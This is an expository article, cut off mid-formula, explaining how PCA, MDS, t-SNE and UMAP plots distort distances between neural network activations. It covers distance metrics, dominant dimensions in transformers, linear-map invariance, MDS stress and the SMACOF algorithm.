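# How two-dimensional plots distort distances between neural network activations

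## Activation vectors and the scatterplots drawn from them

An activation plot is a scatterplot in which each point stands for one input to a neural network, such as a photograph or a sentence. The point's position depends on the numbers that one layer of the network computed for that input. Researchers draw these plots to learn how a trained network arranges its inputs internally. A typical layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers per input, so researchers use a mathematical procedure to reduce them to two coordinates. This procedure places some distant inputs side by side and separates some that were close, and the plot does not show where these distortions are.

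### From an image to 512 numbers

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes a new list to the next layer. ResNet-18, for example, is a small image network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and sorts it into one of 1,000 classes. It learned these classes from the 1.28 million labelled training photographs in ImageNet.

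Most of the network's computation happens in seventeen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layer produces 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, and the seventeenth produces 512 grids of 7 by 7. A pooling step then replaces each of the 512 grids with the average of its 49 numbers, and an eighteenth layer converts the 512 averages into 1,000 class scores.

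Those 512 averages are the image's activation vector at the pooled layer. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input, and each position in the list is a dimension. In the pooled layer, each dimension holds the average response of one filter. ResNet-18 sets negative values to zero just before pooling, so none of the averages is negative.

Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions. If a layer has no more than three units, one can draw its space directly. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes how to do this by giving each unit its own axis, plotting every input at its position, and looking for clusters.

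Analysts usually pick the pooled layer because of its place in the network. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), a study that takes its measurements at this late stage in ten image architectures, gives the reason: the features there are already specialised for the task, but the network has not yet collapsed them into class scores. The last step is simple enough to write down, as *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) does for ResNet-18. If $F(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$, the class scores are

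$$W \cdot F(x) + b,$$

where $W$ holds 512 parameters for each class and $b$ holds one constant for each class. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Whatever the network uses to classify an image therefore passes through these 512 numbers. Two images with identical activation vectors get identical probabilities, however different their pixels.

Each layer of a language model outputs an activation vector for every token (a word or fragment of a word). In LLaMa-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, each of these vectors has 4,096 dimensions. An analyst who wants one point per sentence can average the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence.

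### Why researchers plot them

A single activation vector is very hard to interpret. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a layer of 100 neurons, where none of the 100 values has a specific meaning by itself and any meaning emerges only when an analyst compares many vectors. A scatterplot allows this comparison for thousands of inputs at once. The analyst colours each point by a known property of the input and checks whether the colours separate.

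The colour of a point often stands for its class. If photographs of teapots form one clump at the pooled layer of ResNet-18 and photographs of coffee mugs form another, the layer seems to group its inputs by class. The colour can also stand for a concept the network wasn't trained to label, such as the language or emotion of a sentence. Or it can mark errors, so that the analyst can check whether the teapots the network mistook for mugs lie among the mugs. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) recommends the technique to scientists on similar grounds. Biologists already use these plots on raw measurements, for example to tell tumour cells from healthy ones, and plots of a trained network's hidden layers may reveal attributes of the data that the network has learned.

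### Four projections

A projection is any method that assigns each activation vector a position on a plane. Four of them account for most activation plots.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the full space along which the vectors vary most and then, of the directions at right angles to it, the one along which they vary most. These two directions become the axes of the plot. Each axis is a fixed combination of the layer's dimensions, so a position along it can be meaningful. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, language models played different roles, and the first component of their activations roughly measured how close each role was to the model's default assistant character. As Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) explain in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, PCA assumes that large variance corresponds to meaningful structure,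 which is not true of some data.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of the distances between all pairs of points. It places the points on a plane so that their distances, long and short, match the table with the smallest possible total mismatch, called stress. Because MDS needs only the table, the entries can be any measure of difference. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used a variant, classical MDS, to plot 20 emotions in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They defined the distance between two emotions as how accurately a simple classifier could tell their activation vectors apart.

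t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) makes no attempt to fit all distances. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma explain in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), it works out for each point how likely every other point is to be its neighbour, and then arranges the points on the plane so that they have similar neighbours there. A setting called perplexity, which the analyst chooses, controls how wide a neighbourhood counts.

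*UMAP* (2018) introduced Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), which also aims to preserve neighbourhoods. It links nearby vectors in a graph, then searches for a two-dimensional layout whose graph resembles the original as closely as possible. The analyst sets the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points on the plot. UMAP assumes that the data spread evenly over a curved surface inside the full space, one of three assumptions that *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) lists.

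### Full-space, weighted and plotted distance

Take two images $i$ and $j$ with activation vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ in a layer of $D$ dimensions. For the pooled layer of ResNet-18, $D$ is 512. The full-space distance between them is the ordinary Euclidean distance over all dimensions:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{D} (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}.$$

The weighted distance multiplies each squared difference by a dimension weight $w_k$, a non-negative number that fixes how much dimension $k$ counts:

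$$d^{\,w}_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}.$$

If every weight is 1, the two distances are equal. An analyst may choose other weights to make some dimensions count more and others less. These dimension weights are separate from the network's parameters, which machine learning papers often also call "weights", so changing them alters the plot but not the network.

The plotted distance is the distance between the two points as drawn. If the projection puts image $i$ at the coordinates $(y_{i1}, y_{i2})$ and image $j$ at $(y_{j1}, y_{j2})$, it is

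$$\delta_{ij} = \sqrt{(y_{i1} - y_{j1})^2 + (y_{i2} - y_{j2})^2}.$$

Suppose the activation vectors of two photographs agree in 510 of their 512 dimensions and differ by 3 in one of the remaining two and by 4 in the other. Their full-space distance is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. If the dimension that differs by 4 has a weight of 0 and all other weights are 1, the weighted distance is 3. Raising that dimension's weight to 4 increases the distance to about 8.5. The plotted distance depends on the projection and usually on the other images in the plot. PCA discards differences and adds none, so it draws the pair at a distance of 5 or less unless someone rescales the axes. MDS, t-SNE and UMAP can draw the pair at a distance smaller or larger than 5.

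The numbers on the axes seldom help viewers interpret the plot. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich note in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) that, except in PCA and similar methods, only a point's position relative to other points carries information. Viewers also tend to ignore the overall scale and notice relative distances instead. They group dots that lie close together before paying deliberate attention to them, and assume that the dots in a group share features that the plot does not show.

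Readers of these plots tend to assume that the network represents nearby inputs as similar. This requires both that a small distance on the plot reflects a small distance in the full activation space, and that a small distance in the full space reflects some likeness in how the network processes the two inputs. Either claim can be false while the other is true. In most plots, the first claim cannot hold for every pair of inputs because, as Ros and colleagues point out, any projection to a plane distorts the data unless the data already lay on a two-dimensional surface.

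### Activation plots from 2017 to 2026

Tools for drawing activation plots multiplied around 2016 and 2017. Kahng and colleagues built ActiVis after design sessions with more than 15 Facebook engineers and researchers, and Facebook deployed it on its machine learning platform. A user of ActiVis selects a layer and sees a matrix of each neuron's average activation for each class, along with a t-SNE plot with one dot per input, coloured by its true class. The developers added the plot late in the design process. They had first tried to describe each neuron by summary statistics, but some researchers warned that these could mislead by missing patterns that run across many dimensions. Other work of the period also used projections. Google's Embedding Projector offered an interactive view in three dimensions, ReVACNN applied t-SNE to convolutional networks, and Rauber and colleagues examined both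 plots of inputs and plots of neurons.

An example in the ActiVis paper shows how people were meant to read the plots. An imaginary user, Susan, has trained a network to sort questions into six categories, using a set of 5,500. In the matrix view, the six classes have clearly distinct average patterns at the last hidden layer, which suggests that the network classifies well. In the t-SNE plot of the same layer, the classes overlap, which suggests that it does not. The overlap prompts Susan to check the list of misclassified questions, where she finds that the network has labeled many questions about numbers that begin with "What is" as requests for descriptions.

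Such plots remain standard for image networks. *Neighborhood Feature Pooling for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) shows t-SNE plots of five models side by side, drawn with the same settings and random seed, to compare how well the models separate their classes. It gives a silhouette score under each plot, which measures how compact and well separated the classes are in the original feature space. Because the score does not depend on the projection, readers can check their visual impression against it.

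The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the method with a small network that uses 16 pooled features to tell cats from automobiles. The t-SNE plot shows the two classes mixed together before training and in two clumps afterward. The textbook concludes that the classes now "genuinely live in different neighborhoods" of the feature space. As evidence, it reports that a point's nearest neighbour has the same label 78% of the time after training, up from about 62% before. But it finds those neighbours on the plot, so the percentages confirm the separation visible there and are only indirect evidence about the 16-dimensional space. Finding the nearest neighbours in all 16 dimensions would have tested the conclusion directly.

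Researchers now draw the same kind of plot for language models. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) gives Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same mathematics problems in several languages and plots the activations at each of 28 layers, using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The points cluster by language near the input and output but mix in the middle layers. From this mixing, the paper infers that the middle layers encode meaning more independently of any one language. This inference assumes that points close together in a plot represent similar meanings.

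To look for new patterns, Ning and colleagues recorded activations at six places in every block of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. They used PCA to reduce the LLaMa vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512, which saved memory and time, and then plotted the activations in two dimensions with PCA and UMAP. In the intermediate layers, the outputs of each block's two main components, attention and the multilayer perceptron, fell into clearly separate regions. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented this separation before.

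Some researchers use one method to plot activations and another to analyze them. In *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery*, Grespan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-18 to search 3.7 million galaxies for gravitational lenses, rare systems in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it into arcs or rings. They adapted the network to telescope images, took the 512 numbers per galaxy from the pooled layer, and used PCA to reduce them to the fewest dimensions that retained 99% of the variance. They used UMAP only for pictures, because non-linear methods can produce clusters that the data do not contain.

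Their search relied on nearness in the many-dimensional feature space, not in the plot. After inspecting 3,000 galaxies, they had 34 good lens candidates. They then examined the neighbours of promising objects, because they expected lenses to occupy similar regions of that space, and the total rose to 140. Nearness between activation vectors therefore led them to galaxies that human experts also judged to be alike. But the whole search recovered only about 22% of the good candidates that earlier searches of the same survey had found.

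## What the distance between two activation vectors measures

Even a search that uses no plots, like that of Grespan and colleagues, needs a rule for measuring the distance between two activation vectors. Several rules are in common use, and which of two images is nearer to a third can depend on the rule. A projection starts from one of these rules, so a plot can mislead readers even when the projection preserves every distance.

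### Euclidean, cosine and standardised distance

The distance between two activation vectors is usually Euclidean distance, computed over all their dimensions. It squares the difference in each dimension, so dimensions with large differences count for far more than those with small ones.

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If $\|x\|$ is the length of a vector, then

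$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\sum_k x_{ik}\,x_{jk}}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}, \qquad d^{\,\cos}_{ij} = 1 - \cos(x_i, x_j).$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. It never exceeds 1 at the pooled layer of ResNet-18, because no value there is negative. If an analyst scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so ranking pairs by either distance gives the same order.

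Standardised distance puts every dimension on the same scale. The analyst computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each dimension over a set of inputs, and replaces each value with $z_{ik} = (x_{ik} - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. The means cancel when one vector is subtracted from another, which leaves

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k} (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}.$$

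Standardising the activations is equivalent to using the weighted distance with $w_k = 1/\sigma_k^2$, so each dimension is weighted by one over its variance. Leaving the data unstandardised gives every dimension a weight of 1. An analyst can also set the weights by hand.

The rules can give different nearest neighbours for the same activation vector without any of them being wrong. For example, a layer might have two dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and three images might have activation vectors $A = (10, 1)$, $B = (20, 2)$ and $C = (10, 4)$. By Euclidean distance, $A$ is much closer to $C$ (3) than to $B$ (about 10). By cosine distance, $A$ is closer to $B$, at a distance of 0, because the two vectors point in the same direction. By standardised distance, $A$ is also closer to $B$ (1.4) than to $C$ (3).

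### How one dimension can outweigh 767 others

For two inputs drawn at random, the expected squared difference between their activations in dimension $k$ is $2\sigma_k^2$, twice the variance of that dimension. A dimension's share of the expected squared distance therefore equals its share of the total variance.

If 767 of a layer's 768 dimensions have a variance of 1 and the other has a variance of 2,000, the total variance is 2,767. That one dimension then accounts for $2{,}000/2{,}767$, or about 72%, of the expected squared distance, while each of the others accounts for about 0.04%.

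The large dimension affects a plot even more than its 72% share of the average squared distance suggests, because a plot depends on which pairs are closer than others, and this depends on how much the squared distance varies from pair to pair. Suppose the dimensions are independent and their values follow a bell curve. The 767 ordinary dimensions add about 1,534 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 78. The large dimension adds 4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,700. It accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in squared distance, so a plot based on Euclidean distance would mostly show each input's value in that one dimension. After standardising, each of the 768 dimensions accounts for an equal share of about 0.13%.

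### Dominant dimensions in transformers

In some layers of transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most later language models, a few dimensions account for nearly all the variation in distance between activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all of which have 768 dimensions per layer. They ran Wikipedia articles through the models, sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens and computed the distance between each pair. Then they removed the dimensions with the highest variance and checked how well distances computed from the rest predicted the original ones. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing one dimension changed little, but after they removed three, the other 765 explained only 0.2% of the variance in Euclidean distance. In layer 11, distances computed without the top three dimensions still explained 97%. An analyst comparing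 plots of the two layers could easily mistake this difference for a change in what the network represents.

Timkey and van Schijndel called such dimensions "rogue dimensions". They found that these often respond to a token's position or to punctuation, particularly the first token of the input and full stops. Setting the rogue dimensions of the final layer to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, even though these dimensions dominated the similarity scores. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Standardising also brought the models' similarities closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising, those layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent decline came from the similarity measure.

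In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a more extreme case. They found single values of about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. These values always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero in an early layer cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their mean values made no measurable difference. The model needs these values, but they are nearly constant and carry almost no information about the input.

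The two studies seem to conflict on whether the model needs its largest dimensions, but they intervened at different depths. Sun and colleagues zeroed the values where they first appear, while Timkey and van Schijndel worked on the last layers, where little computation is left to disrupt. The two phenomena probably overlap in GPT-2. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates GPT-2's massive activations in three dimensions (447, 378 and 138), with magnitudes around 3,000.

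As a result, a few tokens lie extremely far from the rest in a plot. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that the length of a single token's vector can dominate a whole layer. PCA's first axis would then separate that token from all others. Averaging over a sentence doesn't remove the problem. In LLaMA2-13B, one dimension has a value of about −1,280 at the first token of every input and ordinary values elsewhere. Its average is then roughly −128 over a 10-token sentence and roughly −64 over a 20-token sentence. A plot of averaged vectors could therefore sort sentences by length, and a reader might mistake this for a difference in meaning.

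When each text's activation vectors are averaged over its tokens, the cosine distance between two texts depends on how long they are. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains that the activation vectors of a layer tend to share a common direction. Averaging over more tokens preserves that direction and shrinks the differences around it, so the cosine distance between longer texts tends to be smaller.

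One dimension dominates much more in some models than in others. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured this dominance in 19 encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into one vector. The table shows the results for seven of them.

| Encoder | Largest dimension's share of variance | Average cosine of two random sentences |
|---|---|---|
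| GPT-2 | 41% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.4% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| BERT-base | 1.5% | 0.55 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.70 |
| BGE-large | 0.2% | 0.31 |

E5-large and BGE-large were trained so that the cosine between two sentences' vectors reflects how similar the sentences are, and no single dimension dominates in either model. Still, the average cosine between two random sentences in E5-large is 0.70. A high average cosine can result from an offset shared by all the vectors, which cancels out of Euclidean distances. Whether a dimension dominates Euclidean distance can be determined only from its share of the variance.

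Parupudi also tested which metrics best match labels of how similar two sentences are. In the nine encoders where the largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the labels. Metrics that limit the influence of large values, for example by comparing only the rank order of the values, scored about 0.055 higher. Plain Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. In the other ten encoders, no metric beat cosine by a useful margin. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised cosine's correlation to 0.42 in the first group but lowered it slightly in the second, where those directions carried information about meaning, so high variance alone doesn't show that a dimension is noise.

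### Distances bunch together in many dimensions

Standardising has a cost. When many independent dimensions count equally, almost all pairs of points end up about the same distance apart.

Suppose the values in two 512-dimensional activation vectors are all drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between the vectors in each dimension has a variance of 2, so their squared distance averages $2 \times 512 = 1{,}024$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8 \times 512} = 64$. The distance itself averages about $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$, with a standard deviation of about $64/(2 \times 32) = 1$.

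In two dimensions, the same calculation gives an average distance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9. As dimensions are added, the standard deviation stays close to 1, while the average grows with the square root of their number. Among 1,000 such points in 512 dimensions, a typical point has its nearest neighbour at a distance of about 29 and its farthest at about 35. The nearest neighbour is still well defined, but it is only slightly closer than the other points. Some projections represent such data badly. For example, t-SNE can show clusters among points that are nearly equidistant.

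Cosines bunch together in the same way. For random vectors in 512 dimensions, they average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so nearly every pair is close to a right angle. In trained networks, cosines can be much higher. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last activation vectors of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia. In vision models with 768 dimensions, *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports low similarity among ordinary tokens but high similarity among outlier tokens, which have large values in the same few dimensions.

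Real activations are also correlated across dimensions, so the distances between them vary more than they would for independent Gaussian values. The size of this difference depends on the metric. In the 768-dimensional layer above, Euclidean distances vary widely, almost entirely because of one dimension. After standardising, they average about 39 with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. If only a few dozen dimensions carry information about the inputs, standardising also gives the uninformative dimensions the same weight as the informative ones.

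### Different distances, identical outputs

Suppose an analyst has settled on a metric and finds two photographs far apart at the pooled layer of ResNet-18. It is tempting to conclude that the network treats them differently. But the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, that is, any multiplication by a matrix $A$ that another matrix, $A^{-1}$, reverses. The class scores are $W \cdot F(x) + b$. Replace every activation vector $F(x)$ with $A F(x)$, and replace the parameters $W$ with $W A^{-1}$. The scores become

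$$W A^{-1} \cdot A F(x) + b = W \cdot F(x) + b.$$

Every image keeps its class probabilities, but most of the distances have changed. The two photographs from earlier differed by 3 in one dimension and by 4 in another, so they were 5 apart. If $A$ multiplies the first of these dimensions by 100 and leaves the other 511 unchanged, their distance becomes about 300.

The same holds for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activation vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a matching change to the probe preserves everything it could read before. An analyst can therefore show that a layer encodes a concept linearly without learning anything about distances in that layer.

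Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this freedom extends. They studied two-layer networks with no nonlinearity and derived a formula that describes all the parameter settings that solve a given task equally well. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they picked a perfect solution whose hidden activation vectors trace the outline of an elephant. The network has learned the hierarchy perfectly, but the shape in a plot of its hidden layer has nothing to do with the hierarchy.

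### What constrains the geometry

Braun and colleagues chose the elephant by hand, and ordinary training may never produce anything like it. A network's architecture also limits which maps it can absorb, partly because of ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. If two units hold 1 and −1, adding them and then applying ReLU gives 0, but applying ReLU first and then adding gives 1. Moving a map that mixes units from one side of ReLU to the other can therefore change the result.

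In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) looked for matrices $A$ that have a partner $B$ satisfying $\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$ for every $x$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. For ReLU, such matrices can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive constant. Reordering leaves all distances unchanged. Multiplying a unit by a constant changes Euclidean and cosine distance, but not standardised distance, because the unit's standard deviation grows by the same factor. This is a good reason to standardise the activations of a ReLU layer.

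The argument doesn't apply to the running activation vector that each block of a transformer reads and adds to. In Llama models, each block first divides this vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{D}$. Later parameters can absorb a rotation of all the vectors, because it leaves their lengths unchanged, but they generally can't absorb the stretching of a single dimension, which changes the lengths. Rotations preserve Euclidean and cosine distance but alter standardised distance, which depends on the axes. The case for standardising the running vector rests on results such as Timkey and van Schijndel's.

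This normalisation also means that a block never receives the raw vector. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, no value can exceed $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ after normalisation, even if it was 2,600 before. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that vectors with massive activations become nearly identical after normalisation, whatever their other dimensions contain. Distances between raw vectors can therefore differ greatly from distances between the normalised vectors that the network uses.

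Training further limits how much distances vary between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set out the linear-map argument, then objected that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to such maps. A linear network trained this way learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random parameters also end up with similar directions of greatest variance. To show this, they coloured images by their positions on the first two principal components of one network and plotted them on those of another, and the colours stayed in order. Euclidean distances depend mainly on these large components, so they are also similar across networks.

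Braun and colleagues reach a compatible result theoretically. Among all the solutions to a task, those with the smallest parameters differ only by rotations and reflections of their hidden vectors, so the distances between those vectors are the same. Networks that tolerate random noise in their parameters must also arrange their inputs in a way that reflects the task. Tolerating noise in the inputs or performing well on new data does not require such an arrangement. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, but simulations with nonlinear networks were consistent with them.

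Distances that recur across networks can still have little to do with the task. Massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, recur in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters with an extra normalisation step after each block, its largest values fell from about 3,800 to 520. This greatly changed the distances between its activations, but the model predicted text slightly better than without the extra step.

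An analyst can instead derive the metric from what the network does with the vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a metric of this kind, developed by Park and colleagues, that places concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. For ResNet-18, a simple choice is the distance between two images' class scores, $\|W F(x_i) - W F(x_j)\|$. Applying an invertible map to the activations doesn't change this distance as long as $W$ changes to compensate. But the distance measures how similar the network's outputs are, and analysts usually plot a hidden layer to see what the outputs leave out.

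## Multidimensional scaling and the distances that cannot fit on a plane

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is the most direct way to plot points according to a chosen distance. But for most data, no two-dimensional layout matches all the distances, and this can happen with as few as four points.

### Raw stress and four equidistant points

Raw stress adds up the squared mismatches between the full-space distances $d_{ij}$ and the plotted distances $\delta_{ij}$ over all pairs of points:

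$$S = \sum_{i<j} (\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2.$$

Because stress squares each error, long distances affect it most. *Two-Dimensional Data Embeddings*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a map of Slovenian cities that MDS draws from road distances. If every distance on the map were 10% off, the 232 km between Koper and Maribor would add about 538 to the stress, while the 30 km between Ljubljana and Kranj would add only 9. MDS therefore tends to sacrifice accuracy in the distances between near neighbours to get the overall arrangement right.

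Now suppose that four images each produce a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ in a different dimension of a layer and 0 in all the others. Any two of their activation vectors differ by $1/\sqrt{2}$ in exactly two dimensions, so all six distances are $\sqrt{1/2 + 1/2} = 1$. In three dimensions, four such points form a regular tetrahedron. On a plane, the layout with the lowest stress is a square, according to de Leeuw (2024), in *Global Minima by Penalized Full-dimensional Scaling*. A square with sides of length $s$ has two diagonals of length $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so its raw stress is

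$$4(s-1)^2 + 2(\sqrt{2}\,s-1)^2 = 8s^2 - (8+4\sqrt{2})\,s + 6.$$

The raw stress is smallest at $s = (2+\sqrt{2})/4$, or about 0.854, where the diagonals are about 1.207 and the stress is $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.172. All six distances should be equal, but the plot shows two of them as 41% longer than the other four. A reader would conclude that each image has two near neighbours and one more distant one.

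### Why enlarging a plot changes its stress

Raw stress depends on the number of points and on the units of distance. Normalised stress removes both effects by comparing the mismatch with the distances themselves:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}.$$

For the best square it is $\sqrt{0.172/6}$, or about 0.169. Despite its name, normalised stress still depends on the size of the plot. If someone multiplies all coordinates by $\alpha$, the numerator under the root becomes

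$$\alpha^2 \sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij}^2 \;-\; 2\alpha \sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij} d_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2,$$

which is a parabola in $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ all points coincide and the normalised stress is 1. For the best MDS layout the parabola has its lowest point at $\alpha = 1$, and by symmetry its value at $\alpha = 2$ equals its value at 0. Doubling the size of an optimal MDS plot therefore always raises its normalised stress to exactly 1. The doubled square has sides of 1.707 and diagonals of 2.414. Its shape is unchanged, but it scores no better than a plot with all four points on one spot.

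This matters when analysts compare projections, because some programs output coordinates between 0 and 1 and others output pixels. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024) plotted a standard dataset of iris flowers with MDS, with t-SNE and at random positions, and could produce all six possible rankings by changing the sizes of the plots. In a larger comparison, *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) enlarged every plot tenfold, and the random positions then scored better than MDS in nearly 80% of trials. Research on graph drawing has the same problem. *Size Should Not Matter* (Ahmed, Erten and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 44 papers from that field and found that only six explained clearly how they handled scale.

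Scale-normalised stress, which Smelser and her co-authors proposed, first resizes each plot to fit the distances as well as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha>0} \frac{\sum_{i<j} (\alpha\,\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{with the minimum at } \alpha = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij} d_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij}^2}.$$

The 2025 paper mistakenly prints $\sum d_{ij}^2$ in the denominator of $\alpha$. This version of stress has no square root, so the square's stress is $0.169^2$, or about 0.029, at any size.

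A low stress score does not guarantee a faithful plot. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE added false patterns, yet the two plots had nearly the same scale-normalised stress.

### How SMACOF lowers the stress

No general formula gives the positions with the lowest stress, so programs start from some layout and improve it step by step. Most of them use an algorithm called SMACOF, short for "scaling by majorizing a complicated function". To see how it works, expand the raw stress:

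$$S = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,\delta_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum is constant and the last is a simple quadratic function of the coordinates. The middle sum causes the difficulty, because each plotted distance contains a square root. As de Leeuw (2024), in *Convergence of SMACOF*, explains, the algorithm gets round this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $z$ is the current layout and $y$ is any other, then

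$$\delta_{ij}(y) \;\ge\; \frac{(y_i - y_j)\cdot(z_i - z_j)}{\delta_{ij}(z)}.$$

The right-hand side contains no square root of the new coordinates. Substituting it for $\delta_{ij}$ in the middle sum gives a quadratic function that is never below the stress and equals it at the current layout. SMACOF moves to the lowest point of this quadratic. The stress there is at most the value of the quadratic, which is at most the current stress, so no step can increase the stress.

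The lowest point has a simple formula, called the Guttman transform. When all pairs count equally, it is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} d_{ij}\,\frac{z_i - z_j}{\delta_{ij}(z)}.$$

One can do the same step with a ruler. For every other point $j$, one marks the spot on the line from $j$ through $i$ at distance $d_{ij}$ from $j$. The new position of $i$ is the average of these marks and its current position, apart from a shift of the whole plot.

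The four equidistant points can start as a square with sides of 1. For any corner, the two adjacent corners are already at the right distance, so their marks fall on the corner itself. The opposite corner is 1.414 away, so its mark lies 0.414 further in. Averaging the three marks with the corner's current position moves the corner by $0.414/4$, or about 0.104, towards the centre. After all four corners move, the diagonals are 1.207 long. This single step produces the square with the lowest raw stress, halving it from 0.343 to 0.172.

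Larger problems take many steps, and the result can depend on the starting layout. If the four points start as an equilateral triangle with one point at its centre, symmetry keeps them in that shape. SMACOF then stops at a triangle with sides of 1.183 and a distance of 0.683 from the centre to each corner. The raw stress of this layout is 0.402, more than twice that of the square.

Such failures also occur on real data. Smelser and colleagues found that PCA had lower scale-normalised stress than MDS in 14% of their trials. The best possible MDS layout never has higher stress than the PCA layout, so in those trials the program had stopped at a worse one. Many programs now start from classical MDS, which gives the same layout as PCA when the distances are Euclidean. An analyst can also run the algorithm from several starts and keep the plot with the lowest stress.

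### Plots without axes

Stress depends only on distances, and rotating, reflecting or shifting a plot leaves all its distances unchanged. Every MDS plot is therefore one of infinitely many equally good ones, and its horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning. The map of Slovenia in *Two-Dimensional Data Embeddings* came out upside down, although the cities were in roughly the right places relative to each other. A cluster of teapot images can appear on the left in a plot of one layer and on the right in a plot of the next without having moved relative to the other images.

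Before comparing two plots of the same inputs, an analyst should therefore match them by Procrustes alignment. This procedure shifts both plots so that their averages lie at the origin, then finds the rotation or reflection $R$ and the scale $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \| s\,R\,y_i - z_i \|^2,$$

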